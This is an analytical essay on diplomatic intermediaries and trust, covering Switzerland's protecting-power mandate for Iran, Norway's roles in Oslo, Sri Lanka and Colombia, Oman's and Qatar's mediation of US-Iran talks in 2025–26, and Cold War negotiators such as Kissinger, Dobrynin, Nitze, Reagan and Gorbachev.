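In February 2026, Switzerland was still hosting talks between the United States and Iran, with Oman as mediator, while the Americans and Israelis prepared to attack Iran without warning the Swiss. In March, Switzerland closed its embassy in Tehran and the ambassador left by road. The Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA, 2026) said it could carry out its protecting power mandate "independently of geographical location", and the channel between the United States and Iran stayed open. Four staff returned to Tehran in April but could not yet offer consular services.

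The war revived an argument in Switzerland over whether to keep the mandate. Gerhard Pfister, a member of parliament from the Centre Party, called Switzerland's good offices "very bad services to the Iranian people" and thought the war had made the mandate unnecessary. Franziska Roth, a Social Democratic senator, said the mandate was the main reason Switzerland treated a brutal regime softly, and that because of it the government had not adopted some of the European Union's sanctions.

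Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* (2026) reports that others wanted to keep the mandate. Elisabeth Schneider-Schneiter, from Pfister's own party, wanted Switzerland to use its position to help calm the conflict and to offer Geneva for negotiations. Roland Rino Büchel of the right-wing Swiss People's Party thought the mandate was overrated and mostly about consular services such as visas, but he still considered closing the channel "bad and pointless".

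Roth's objection is the more serious one. Delivering American messages seems unlikely to keep Iran's rulers in power, but if the mandate led Switzerland to soften its sanctions, some of the harm fell on Iranians who oppose those rulers. Switzerland could address this by deciding on sanctions separately from the mandate. Iran might then withdraw its consent to the mandate, but it might not, since it tolerated the sanctions of 2010–12.

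Events that spring also showed how limited the Swiss role was. In April, Welti (2026) argued in *Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran* that neither side could fully trust Pakistan, which was hosting talks, because it had bombed Iranian territory in 2024 and had helped the Afghan Taliban against American troops. He contrasted it with Switzerland, which is not known for bombing other countries. Welti had a stake in the argument because he had held the ambassadorship and co-founded a diplomatic consultancy. In June the Americans and Iranians met at the Bürgenstock, a Swiss resort, to discuss carrying out a memorandum they had just signed. Pakistan and Qatar mediated, while Switzerland provided the venue and security. The meeting also set up a direct line between the two sides to prevent incidents in the Strait of Hormuz, for messages the Swiss might once have carried.

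Another difficulty was that the Swiss channel led to Iran's foreign ministry, so even accurately delivered messages might not reach the people who could make the decision. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by mid-May, American negotiators could not tell whether the Iranians they were meeting spoke for the Revolutionary Guard, the country's most powerful military force. They approached the Guard's leaders through Nechirvan Barzani, the president of Iraq's Kurdish region. In 2003, Washington had had similar doubts about who spoke for Iran.

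On 27 September 2026, just over 70 per cent of Swiss voters and every canton rejected a proposal to write a stricter form of neutrality into the constitution. The proposal was a reaction to the sanctions against Russia. It would have banned sanctions against countries at war unless the United Nations had imposed them, and restricted military cooperation with other countries. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said this was "not a vote against neutrality" and that Switzerland would continue to decide on sanctions case by case (Xinhua, *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality*, 2026).

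A constitutional ban would have made Swiss behaviour easier to predict. Russia might have welcomed it, but Ukraine could have seen it as a promise never to act against an invader. Under the present policy, a government that relies on the Swiss cannot be sure they will stay out of its next war.

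## Norway, Oman and Qatar as go-betweens

Swiss diplomats in Tehran try to add nothing to the messages they carry. Norway, Oman and Qatar usually do more. They look for adversaries who might be willing to talk, they host or pay for the meetings, and they sometimes suggest terms.

Small countries like Norway, Oman and Qatar are useful to a government that wants to talk to an enemy in secret. The government can deny the talks are happening, especially if a research institute or a businessman sent the invitation, and few officials need to know. Norway and Qatar, both rich from oil and gas, can pay for years of flights and hotels and promise aid if the talks succeed. They can also keep a channel open through years of failure. None of the three can force anyone to accept a deal, which makes them safe to invite but can leave the weaker party with little protection from the stronger one.

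### The Oslo channel, January to September 1993

On 20 January 1993, two Israeli academics met three officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in the small Norwegian town of Sarpsborg. Until the day before, Israeli law had banned contact with the PLO. The historian Hilde Henriksen Waage (2005) traces how these meetings led to an agreement eight months later in *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks*.

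Yasser Arafat, the PLO's leader, suggested Norway as a channel as early as 1979. He wanted a go-between that both Israel and the United States would listen to, and Norway was a US ally and one of Israel's best friends in Europe. Israel ignored the idea for years. By 1992 it had a new government, and the official talks in Washington, which excluded the PLO, had stalled.

Fafo, a Norwegian research institute headed by Terje Rød-Larsen, provided cover for the meetings. His wife, Mona Juul, worked in the foreign minister's office. If the meetings became public, Israel could say that a few academics had attended a seminar. Fafo also suited both sides because, as Rød-Larsen wrote in a letter quoted in Waage's *Postscript to Oslo* (2008), they had wanted to "avoid the reporting and filing routines which civil servants are bound by".

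At first the Norwegians stayed out of the negotiating room. They booked the flights, paid the bills and reassured whichever side was getting discouraged. Both delegations got the same kind of cars and hotel rooms, and often the same food. Under the ground rules, everyone had to keep the talks secret, either side could withdraw anything it had proposed, and nobody was to dwell on past grievances. The rule about grievances helped the delegations start drafting quickly, but it probably hurt the Palestinians more than the Israelis, since much of the Palestinians' case rested on what had happened to them since 1948.

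By March they had a joint draft. Israel would leave Gaza, which would come under a temporary Egyptian or international trusteeship, and Palestinians would gradually take over powers in the West Bank. Israel's deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, had followed the talks from the beginning and had told the foreign minister, Shimon Peres, and the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, about them after the first meeting. But the Palestinians did not know whether Israel's leaders had even heard of the talks. In early May the chief PLO negotiator, Ahmed Qurei, threatened to stop unless Israel sent officials.

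Israel then sent Uri Savir, the most senior civil servant in its foreign ministry, and later Yoel Singer, a former army lawyer. Singer rewrote the draft, taking out the trusteeship, binding arbitration and any Palestinian self-rule in East Jerusalem. In July the Palestinians came back with 26 demands, and the talks nearly collapsed.

By then Norway had a new foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, who wanted to take part himself. He met Arafat in Tunis on 13 and 20 July, after the Israelis told him what to ask and which points they would not give up. Arafat wanted a road between Gaza and the West Bank that Israel would not control. Holst suggested the phrase "safe passage", which would commit Israel to much less. He then wrote to Peres that he thought Arafat would accept it.

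Israel and the PLO settled their last differences by telephone on 18 August. Peres was in Stockholm and would not speak to Arafat directly, so Holst spoke for him. Arafat, in Tunis, spent eight hours discussing the agreement's legal wording in a language he spoke badly. The two sides initialled the agreement in Oslo two days later. Holst then helped negotiate letters in which Israel and the PLO recognised each other, and they signed the agreement in Washington on 13 September.

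### Working on the stronger side's terms

Waage argues that Norway ended up working on Israel's terms because it had no power over Israel. Norway could offer the PLO aid and the prospect of recognition, and warn that a better deal would never come. It had no similar offer or threat to make to Israel, which could walk away with little to lose. So the Norwegians pressed the PLO. On this view, they were mainly protecting the talks and their own part in them, whatever they thought of Israel's positions. The identical cars and hotel rooms made the two delegations feel equal, although Israel was occupying land that the PLO wanted for a state.

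Her best evidence is that, after his meetings with Arafat, Holst sent Rød-Larsen and Juul to Israel with his letter to Peres and, according to Waage's later article, his full minutes of the first conversation. They were also there to answer questions about Arafat's tone and body language. Arafat must have expected Holst to pass on his position, but perhaps not a record of how firmly he seemed to hold it. Waage found no sign that the Norwegians told the PLO where Israel might give way.

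Jan Egeland, Norway's deputy foreign minister at the time, told Waage that Norway's role had always been to persuade reluctant Israelis to negotiate with overeager Palestinians. He also argued that an imperfect peace was better than a perfect war. Rød-Larsen was angrier, and said that Waage had misquoted him and had no solid sources.

Egeland's reply is convincing about the early months but less so about the summer, when Israel was already negotiating and Norway was mostly pressing Arafat. Even then, some of Norway's help went to the PLO. Holst warned Peres that Arafat could not win support for a deal that left out the West Bank town of Jericho. Rabin had strongly opposed including it, but it was in the final agreement. The PLO also accepted the terms knowingly. It had lost much of its money and support after siding with Iraq in 1990, and the agreement made it politically important again.

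Rød-Larsen had a point about the sources. Waage found no Norwegian documents on the channel in the foreign ministry's files for January to September 1993. She relied on interviews and published accounts, including memoirs by Israeli negotiators, who may have exaggerated how helpful the Norwegians were. But Rød-Larsen was partly responsible, because he refused to give his large private archive to the Norwegian state. Using Fafo had kept the talks secret, but it also made the go-betweens' conduct harder to check afterwards.

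That changed in November 2026, when Norway's National Archives put papers from the ministry and Rød-Larsen online (*Arkivene etter Oslo-prosessen*, 2026). Batalden and Möhring (2026), in *Rød-Larsen og Juuls private Oslo-arkiv er offentliggjort*, put the collection at several thousand pages covering twenty years. Historians can now check Waage's account against these papers. Even before the release, the journalist Odd Karsten Tveit, an admirer of the channel who had seen many of the missing papers for a 2005 book, had moved closer to her view. He told Science Norway, in *Epstein-friend scrutinised over secret archive*, that the accords "primarily served Israeli interests".

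Waage thinks only a superpower, or the international community acting together, could have imposed a fair settlement. That may be true, but the United States, the obvious candidate, had closer ties to Israel than Norway did. It tried to broker a final agreement at Camp David in 2000 and failed.

### Sri Lanka's ceasefire monitors

In Sri Lanka, Norway also had to judge whether the parties were keeping their word. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, had been fighting since the 1980s for a separate state for the Tamil minority in the mostly Sinhalese country. In February 2002, Norway brokered a ceasefire between the Tigers and the government.

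The agreement set up the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission, with unarmed monitors from the five Nordic countries. Norway chose the mission's head, who had the final say on what the agreement meant. Local committees, each with two government nominees, two Tiger nominees and one monitor, dealt with complaints. The mission investigated and could rule that one side had broken the ceasefire, but it could not punish anyone.

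By April 2007 the monitors had ruled against the Tigers more than 3,800 times and against the government about 350 times. Many Sinhalese still thought Norway was on the Tigers' side, because the rulings changed so little. Norwegian diplomats kept meeting the Tigers, who were still recruiting children and killing opponents. If Norway had pushed for penalties, the Tigers might have left the talks that Norway was trying to save. Jeganaathan's *Norway In Sri Lanka* lists the country's roles as diplomatic broker, arbiter of the ceasefire and funder of aid. A country with only one of these roles would have had fewer reasons to be lenient with either side.

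Critics also objected to Norway treating the Tigers, whom several governments had banned as terrorists, as equal partners of an elected government. They complained that its embassy helped the Tigers import a radio transmitter in 2002, although the Sri Lankan prime minister's office had approved this. The next year President Chandrika Kumaratunga, a rival of the prime minister, demanded the removal of the mission's Norwegian head, whom she accused of alerting the Tigers to a naval operation against one of their ships.

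After the European Union banned the Tigers as terrorists in 2006, they also insisted that monitors from EU countries leave. Sweden, Denmark and Finland withdrew their monitors, who made up most of the mission's staff. Full-scale war had resumed by then. The government formally ended the ceasefire in January 2008 and destroyed the Tigers in May 2009, in an offensive that may have killed as many as 40,000 civilians, according to a UN panel.

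*Pawns of Peace* (2011), an evaluation commissioned by Norway's aid agency, Norad, concluded that Norway had helped to produce a ceasefire in Sri Lanka but failed to bring peace. Neither side was ready for the compromises a settlement needed, and each used the process for its own purposes. Norway had little leverage over them and too little support from stronger countries, especially India. The evaluation argued that Norway should have considered leaving earlier, once the ceasefire existed mainly on paper, because staying made it look responsible for an agreement that nobody was keeping.

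The evaluation team had access to the foreign ministry's archives in Oslo, according to *Pawns of peace*, a summary from CMI, the Norwegian institute that led the work. But it could not interview the Sri Lankan government, as Norad's *Could Norway have stopped the war in Sri Lanka?* acknowledges, so the evaluation is better evidence of what the Norwegians thought than of why the government turned against them. *The Norwegian study a critique* (2011), published on the Sri Lankan website Groundviews, called the evaluation useful but fundamentally flawed because it interpreted the war using the ideas of Western peacemakers. Still, the evaluation's criticism of Norway carries some weight because a Norwegian agency paid for the work.

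### Guarantors in Colombia

Norway's job in Colombia was narrower, and the talks succeeded. In February 2012 the Colombian government began secret talks in Havana with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army it had fought for almost fifty years. Norway and Cuba, the guarantors, sat in on the negotiations, witnessed each side's promises and helped when the talks were in trouble. The two delegations negotiated directly and wrote their own terms.

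FARC's leaders trusted Cuba, a communist state where they could live safely during the talks. The Colombian government was more comfortable with Norway, which was also on good terms with Washington. So neither guarantor had to be equally close to both sides. When FARC captured an army general in November 2014, the government suspended the talks. The guarantors helped arrange his release, and he was free within two weeks.

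The Colombian government and FARC signed an agreement in September 2016, and after voters narrowly rejected it, they signed a revised version that November. FARC then handed over nearly 9,000 weapons. The United Nations verified the handover, which spared Norway from having to rule against either party as it had in Sri Lanka.

That division of work was sensible, but it probably wasn't the main reason for the success. The Colombian army had weakened FARC but couldn't defeat it, and both sides had reason to think that more fighting would gain them little. Sri Lanka's government, by contrast, thought it could win outright and went on to do so.

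Cuba's later conduct is better evidence of how far a party could rely on a guarantor. In January 2019 the National Liberation Army (ELN), another Colombian guerrilla group, bombed a police academy in Bogotá and killed more than 20 people. Its negotiators were in Havana for separate talks, and Colombia asked Cuba to hand them over. Cuba refused because it, Norway and other countries had signed a protocol promising the negotiators a safe return if the talks broke down. Norway agreed that the protocol still applied. The United States cited Cuba's refusal when it put the country back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2021. Cuba presumably had political reasons for refusing as well, but it was penalized for keeping its promise.

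### What connects Oman and Qatar to both sides

Oman and Qatar are often called neutral, but both are deeply involved with the governments they help.

| | Oman | Qatar |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to the United States | Has let American forces use its bases since 1980 | Houses Al Udeid, the largest American base in the Middle East |
| Ties to Iran | Iranian troops helped its sultan defeat a rebellion in the 1970s; the two countries face each other across the Strait of Hormuz | Shares the world's largest gas field with Iran |
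| Other American adversaries it has hosted | Yemen's Houthi movement | Hamas and the Afghan Taliban |

Oman built its role with Washington through small jobs. In 2009, Iran arrested three American hikers near its border with Iraq. Salem al-Ismaily, an Omani businessman close to Sultan Qaboos, helped get them out over the next two years, and Oman arranged their bail. This showed American officials that the Omanis could reach decision-makers in Tehran, an assurance they had lacked when they received Tim Guldimann's fax.

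In July 2012 two American officials flew to Muscat, the Omani capital, to meet Iranians in secret. More senior officials followed in March 2013. These early meetings achieved little, but the channel was already in place when Iran elected a more moderate president that June. The two sides then worked out much of the interim nuclear agreement that Iran and six powers announced in Geneva in November. The United States did not tell Israel about the meetings until September. If the meetings had leaked earlier, opponents in Iran and the United States could have attacked them before they had produced any results.

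Qatar is more visible and has more to spend. It let Hamas open a political office in Doha in 2012, and says it did so at Washington's request, to give the Americans a way to reach the group. The Taliban opened an office there in 2013, and in 2020 the United States signed its withdrawal agreement with them in Doha. In 2023, according to Swissinfo, Qatar mediated a deal that freed American prisoners in Iran and unfroze $6 billion of Iranian money.

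Qatar would be of little use as a go-between without its ties to violent groups. American officials who want to reach Hamas need someone who can get its leaders to a meeting, which a country that had always avoided them could not do. Critics say that Qatar gives such groups comfort and respectability, and that is a fair objection, particularly when their leaders live well in Doha while people at home suffer.

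### Attacks on Qatar and war during Oman's talks

These ties also make Qatar a target. On 23 June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in reply to the American bombing of its nuclear sites. Iran had given warning, and nobody was killed. Within hours, Qatar was helping persuade Iran to accept a ceasefire.

On 9 September Israeli aircraft bombed a building in Doha where Hamas leaders were discussing an American ceasefire proposal for Gaza. The leaders survived, but the attack killed five other Hamas members and a Qatari security officer. The base did not protect Qatar from an ally of the United States, but it may have helped afterwards. Later that month Netanyahu apologised to Qatar's prime minister in a call from the White House, and Trump signed an order promising to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to American security. Qatar resumed mediating and helped produce the Gaza ceasefire in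 October.

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, two days before Oman was due to host another round of nuclear talks between the United States and Iran. The talks resumed in Oman in early February 2026 and then moved to Geneva. *Minister meets with US negotiators in Geneva* (2026), from Oman's Foreign Ministry, reports that on the morning of 26 February the foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, met the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner to go over Iran's proposals and the Americans' answers and questions.

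That day he announced "significant progress" and said technical experts would meet in Vienna the following week (Oman's Foreign Ministry, *Minister says significant progress in US–Iran negotiations*, 2026). Meanwhile, the United States was gathering a massive fleet of warships and aircraft in the region (Brodersen, Gambrell and Lidman, *US and Iran hold another round of indirect nuclear talks*, 2026). The attack on Iran began two days later.

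Albusaidi may have been right about the progress, but a mediator can know exactly what each delegation has offered and still not know whether one government has decided on war. Even if he had known, Oman could not have stopped the war. Iran had now been attacked twice while Oman was arranging or running talks, and had reason to wonder whether negotiating made it safer.

### Messages between Washington and Tehran since the war began

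Iran soon fired on Gulf countries, including Oman and Qatar. Qatar said it would not mediate while Iran was attacking it. In June 2025, Iran had fired a single salvo with a warning, but this time the attacks continued. Mediating under fire could have looked like rewarding the attacks and would have been hard to explain to people in Doha.

Pakistan took over as go-between. It borders Iran and was on good terms with both governments, and its army chief, Asim Munir, had a direct line to Trump. *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the US-Iran deal* (Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pakistani team passed messages over a secure system and warned its staff that a leak could mean life in prison. A truce followed in April, and then a high-level meeting in Islamabad.

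By mid-May the talks were stuck, the attacks on Qatar had stopped, and both governments asked Qatar to help. Iran had recently bombed Qatar, so its request is fairly good evidence that it found Qatar useful, but weaker evidence about whether it trusted Qatar.

The mediators did more than deliver messages. According to Ahmed and colleagues, they persuaded Iran to promise in the draft to dilute its enriched uranium, in return for American promises to waive oil sanctions and gradually release frozen money. On 11 June Qatar's emir telephoned Trump and urged him to hold off on new strikes, and Trump then cancelled them. Three days later Israel bombed Beirut, and Qatari mediators in Tehran convinced Iran not to retaliate. The United States and Iran signed their memorandum on 17 June.

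This account comes from unnamed officials, half of them Pakistani, who had some reason to make the mediators look important. If it is broadly accurate, a small state can sometimes persuade the stronger side as well, which Waage thought Norway could not do with Israel in 1993. Qatar had more leverage than Norway, with an American base, a great deal of money and an emir who could reach Trump by phone. But the emir was asking Trump to wait for a deal that was nearly finished, which is easier than persuading a president to accept terms he dislikes.

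The memorandum gave the United States and Iran 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme, but they did not. *Behind the denials* (Vujanovic, 2026) found that by August intermediaries were at work while Washington and Tehran gave conflicting accounts of whether they were negotiating. In late November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying ideas between the two sides, according to APA's *Iran's FM* (2026).

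On 3 December the American vice-president, JD Vance, met senior officials from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates at the White House. Axios reports that he wanted both countries to tell Iran the same thing. Small differences between what two go-betweens say can look like a change of policy. The Qataris mostly talk to Iran's civilian leaders, and a few weeks before the meeting they had passed on a letter from Vance about restarting negotiations. The Emiratis talk to the commander of the Revolutionary Guard. They aren't actively mediating, but they tell Washington what they hear.

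Iran and the United States have no direct talks planned. Iran wants the United States to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade first, and Washington refuses to make concessions in exchange for a meeting. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) describes a draft interim agreement that Qatar has given both sides. Under the draft, the United States would lift the blockade and release some Iranian money, and Iran would let the nuclear agency's inspectors into the bombed sites. Iran would then reopen the Strait of Hormuz under an arrangement it has made with Oman, to which Washington objects. As of 5 December, Iran was studying the draft and the White House had not responded.

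## Personal rapport and the reputation of individual negotiators

Qatar's emir could reach Donald Trump by telephone in June 2026 partly because he rules a country that hosts a large American base. Trump may also have trusted him personally. It is usually hard to separate the influence of a negotiator's office from that of personal trust, because the same person has both. It is easier when a negotiator acts without authority, or leaves and a successor takes over the office without the friendships.

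### Kissinger and Dobrynin

In February 1969, a month after taking office, President Richard Nixon told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that he wanted a direct link between the White House and the Soviet leaders. Moscow agreed, and Dobrynin began meeting Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, in private. By 1971 this back channel was the main route for business between the two governments. The two men used it to break deadlocks over missile limits and access to West Berlin, and to arrange Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972.

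Kissinger and Dobrynin were useful to each other mainly because of whom they spoke for. Kissinger helped write his own instructions and saw Nixon almost every weekday. Dobrynin had less say in policy, but his reports went to the top of the Soviet government. The channel did not depend entirely on Dobrynin. When he was away in December 1971, during the India-Pakistan war, his colleague Yuli Vorontsov met Kissinger in his place.

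Dobrynin's personal qualities still helped. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger writes that Dobrynin understood that "a reputation for reliability is an important asset in foreign policy". The two men took their own notes and had no official record, yet both later said they never disagreed during the talks about what either had said before.

In 2007 the American and Russian governments published both sets of notes. Burr (2007), in *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador*, points out some differences. In September 1970, for example, Kissinger recorded telling Dobrynin that relations had reached a "turning point" over a Soviet submarine base in Cuba. Dobrynin's report, usually the fuller of the two, does not mention this. Burr suggests that Kissinger may have added some tough language to please Nixon. Each man may have slanted his reports to suit his own side, but the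 differences are not evidence that they misled each other.

Kissinger and Dobrynin were not candid with each other, though. Kissinger admits that both sometimes used arguments "to serve the moment". Dobrynin said Moscow wanted calm in Indochina while it was sending large quantities of weapons there. Kissinger told Dobrynin about his secret trip to Beijing in July 1971 only after he had made it. Each could rely only on the other's messages really coming from his leader, and on replies getting back to that leader.

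The secrecy caused problems at home. In February 1972 Kissinger told Dobrynin how much Secretary of State William Rogers knew, so that Dobrynin would not give anything away when he met Rogers. Kissinger also could not discuss the secret talks with State Department experts. Burr thinks these experts might have stopped him from initially agreeing to leave submarine missiles out of the proposed freeze, which caused great complications later. Kissinger replies that government committees had prepared most of the positions he used, but he concedes that the channel worked best while the rest of the government did not know about it. Once officials found out, they took the hardest line they could and left him to make the concessions.

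### The walk in the woods

Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky got on well but lacked their governments' support. In 1982 they led the American and Soviet delegations at talks in Geneva on intermediate-range missiles. NATO was preparing to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe in response to the Soviet SS-20. By July they had been meeting twice a week for more than eight months, according to Time, and they also saw each other informally.

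On 16 July they went for a walk in the mountains, and Nitze suggested a deal that nobody in Washington had authorised. The United States would give up its Pershing II missiles, against which the Soviets had no defence. The Soviets would cut their SS-20s to match the slower American cruise missiles. Rowny, an American general running separate talks on long-range weapons, recalled in *Engineer Memoirs* that Nitze would not discuss the idea even with his own team.

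Both governments rejected the deal, and by Rowny's account Moscow did so first. Rowny was relieved, because he thought the United States would never have got a satisfactory treaty without the Pershings. *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), published by the American diplomatic history association ADST, partly supports him by attributing the 1987 treaty to NATO's unity, Gorbachev's rise and Moscow's wish to be rid of the Pershings. That judgment is easier to make in hindsight, but two negotiators who trust each other can certainly agree on something that is bad for one of their countries.

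The Soviet government later tried to exploit the relationship. In November 1983, shortly before the first American missiles were due, Kvitsinsky telephoned Nitze at home late at night and asked to meet. In Geneva's botanic garden the next day, he said he had been instructed to tell Nitze that Moscow would accept if the Americans proposed that each side cut 572 from its total. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reports that Nitze agreed to relay the message but warned that Washington would not turn a Soviet proposal into an American one.

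Three days after the meeting, Washington told Nitze to refuse. The next day Soviet ambassadors informed five European governments that Nitze had made the offer himself. Time wrote that this could have confused the West German parliament. Kvitsinsky had been open about acting on instructions, and he may not have known how Moscow would use the conversation. Nitze was on his guard anyway, despite the hours they had spent together.

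### Reagan and Gorbachev

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had the authority that Nitze and Kvitsinsky lacked. When Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, Reagan expected little change from him. They met at four summits between 1985 and 1988. *Trust or verification* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) traces how Gorbachev's opinion of Reagan changed.

At Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev promised that neither country would seek military superiority. Two months later, Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000 and was disappointed when the Americans turned him down. Later in 1986, he accepted on-site inspections in a separate agreement on military activity in Europe, although his generals and the KGB opposed them. The chief of the general staff repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of treason.

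At Reykjavik that October, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not give up his plan for a missile defence. Gorbachev went home without an agreement but told Dobrynin that he could work with Reagan. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles depend on limits on missile defence. In June he accepted inspections at missile plants, and in July he offered to remove the missiles from Asia as well as Europe. He and Reagan signed the treaty in December.

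Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev would not have taken these risks without coming to trust Reagan. The Americans did not match his concessions, but they did not take advantage of them either. They did not try to undermine the Soviet government, kept negotiating on weapons despite quarrels over human rights and spying, and avoided gloating.

The main objection is that the Soviet economy was so weak that any leader would have had to make concessions. Wheeler and colleagues accept that the economy mattered but point out that Gorbachev's closest rivals for the leadership in 1985 would probably have been more confrontational. This is a good argument for Gorbachev's importance but a weaker one for the importance of his trust in Reagan, because he might have made the same offers to any president who did not exploit them.

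Some evidence for trust also comes from memoirs. In his memoirs, Gorbachev called his April 1987 meeting with US Secretary of State George Shultz a milestone, but at the time he complained of American "extortion" and told colleagues that Shultz had brought nothing new.

### Theories of trust between enemy leaders

Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) sets out a general theory of this. Leaders who think an enemy is hostile tend to dismiss a friendly gesture as a trick. Many scholars think the gesture will be believed if the side making it gives up or risks enough. Wheeler argues that the other side has to recognise that sacrifice or risk, and that leaders read such gestures correctly only once they have formed a relationship.

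For that to happen, each leader must first be able to see that the other may be acting out of fear, and that their own side may have caused that fear. When they meet, they pick up cues about each other's trustworthiness. If the process goes far enough, they stop calculating the risk of betrayal altogether, which Wheeler calls "bonding trust". This goes well beyond Russell Hardin's idea of trust as a judgement about the other person's interests, and beyond anything Kissinger and Dobrynin describe.

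Marcus Holmes, a political scientist, argues that leaders can learn about each other's intentions by meeting in person. He bases this on findings from social neuroscience, according to William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy*. In *Social bonding in diplomacy*, Holmes and Wheeler (2019) try to explain why only some leaders get on. They list four conditions: the leaders are physically together, outsiders are kept out, both leaders attend to the same thing, and they share a mood.

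Understanding someone better does not always help. After meeting Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961, John F. Kennedy said he knew better where they both stood, but he also felt Khrushchev had beaten him badly. Holmes and Wheeler think the meeting encouraged Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

Wheeler's book has three main cases, and only the American–Soviet one produced both a bond and an agreement. The Indian and Pakistani prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, came to trust each other in 1998 and 1999. Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, then wrecked their peace process by attacking Indian positions at Kargil. In the third case, Barack Obama and Iran's supreme leader never met.

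In Jervis, Stein and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-4* (2019), the reviewer Janice Gross Stein offers a good counterexample. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely, but the peace they made with American help has lasted for decades. Wheeler replies that they needed the Americans because Begin misread Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem. That may reconcile the case with his theory, but it also suggests that a determined mediator can help leaders make peace even if they aren't friends.

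Leaders can also fake a bond. Donald Trump and North Korea's Kim Jong-un both said they trusted each other after they met in 2018, but their second summit failed and Kim resumed missile tests. Wheeler acknowledges that either man, or both, may have been pretending to get a better deal.

### How well people detect lies

Laboratory experiments suggest that most people are bad at telling when someone is lying, which is a reason to doubt that leaders can read each other in person. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who had judged whether others were lying, without training or special aids. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the true statements but only 47 per cent of the lies. Experience did not improve accuracy, according to *Lie defectives* in Science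 News.

Later work has improved on that figure by having people judge only how detailed a statement is, rather than watch the speaker's face. Verschuere and colleagues (2023) ran nine studies, some with live interviews, for *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*. People who used this method could tell lies from truths fairly consistently, while those who relied on intuition did no better than chance. In two of the studies, people using the method were right 59 and 66 per cent of the time, according to *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*.

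Seeing the speaker does not seem to help people much in spotting lies. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) gave 246 people the same kind of personal stories as video, audio or a transcript, and found no significant difference in how well they detected the lies.

These experiments are not much like diplomacy. The participants mostly judged short statements by strangers, with little at stake, and could not check anything afterwards. Kissinger and Dobrynin met for years, and each could compare what the other said with what the other's government did. A leader's intentions are also harder to judge than a single statement, because they can change.

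But familiarity did not always help Dobrynin. On 5 May 1972, after talking to Kissinger, he reported that Nixon's wish for a successful summit was restraining him from major military action against North Vietnam. Three days later Nixon announced that he was escalating the war. Dobrynin was right that Nixon wanted the summit, but he apparently did not consider that Nixon might escalate and gamble that Moscow would go ahead with the summit anyway, which it did.

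### Reputation as a bond

A negotiator may be honest for the simpler reason that getting caught in a lie could end their career. Their reputation then works like a bond, a deposit they forfeit if they misbehave.

Suppose that after each mission a mediator has a 90 per cent chance of getting another, which means nine more missions on average. If a lie has a 50 per cent chance of coming out, and exposure would end the career, a mediator who lies loses an average of four and a half missions. A lie that brings a gain worth two missions would therefore leave the mediator worse off on average. A mediator near retirement, with only a 50 per cent chance of further work each time, has an average of one more mission and would lose half a mission by lying, so the same lie would leave this mediator better off. If the gain is large enough, say worth twenty missions, both mediators would be better off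 lying.

Dobrynin had a lot to lose. He was ambassador under six American presidents, as the Nixon Foundation (2017) notes, and in 1971 Kissinger joked that Dobrynin would be leaving government much later than he would. Nitze was in his mid-seventies when he went for his walk. That probably made it easier for him to risk his job on an unauthorised offer, so having less to lose can make a negotiator bolder as well as less honest. (He did not lose it, and in Reagan's second term he reported directly to Shultz.)

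Negotiators' reputations give much less protection against lies by their own governments. In September 1962 Dobrynin assured Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Moscow had not told Dobrynin that it was already doing so. Robert Kennedy still worked with him the next month to settle the crisis, perhaps because he thought Dobrynin had been deceived too, or because he had few other ways to reach Khrushchev quickly.

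Secrecy also weakens the bond, since future clients may never hear about a lie told in private. Historians had to wait more than thirty years to compare Kissinger's notes with Dobrynin's. Mediators may also want to be known for producing agreements more than for honesty, which gives them a reason to press whichever side is easier to move, as the Oslo organisers arguably did with the Palestinians.

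A mediator's record of success is also hard to interpret because parties that are ready to settle can choose a well-known mediator, who then gets credit for an easy case. Norway did much better in Colombia than in Sri Lanka, mainly because the Colombian parties were readier to stop fighting. A record can also understate a mediator's skill, if governments call in a famous mediator only after everyone else has failed. A fair test would compare mediators in equally difficult conflicts, but it is hard to know how difficult a conflict is until someone has tried to end it.

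### When the person leaves

Kissinger kept using the channel with Dobrynin after he became secretary of state in 1973. They now met mostly at the State Department, supported by its ordinary procedures, so the arrangement became less personal even though the same two men were involved. Paulauskas (2012) argues in *Moscow on the Potomac*, a study of the Soviet embassy in those years, that personal diplomacy strengthened détente at first but had its limits.

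Reagan's trust in Gorbachev did not automatically pass to his successor, George H. W. Bush. Bush came away from the Malta summit in December 1989 with a good opinion of Gorbachev, but within months he was wondering whether he could rely on Gorbachev's word that there would be no violence against the independence movements in the Baltic republics. Wheeler takes this as a case where a personal bond coexisted with continued calculation.

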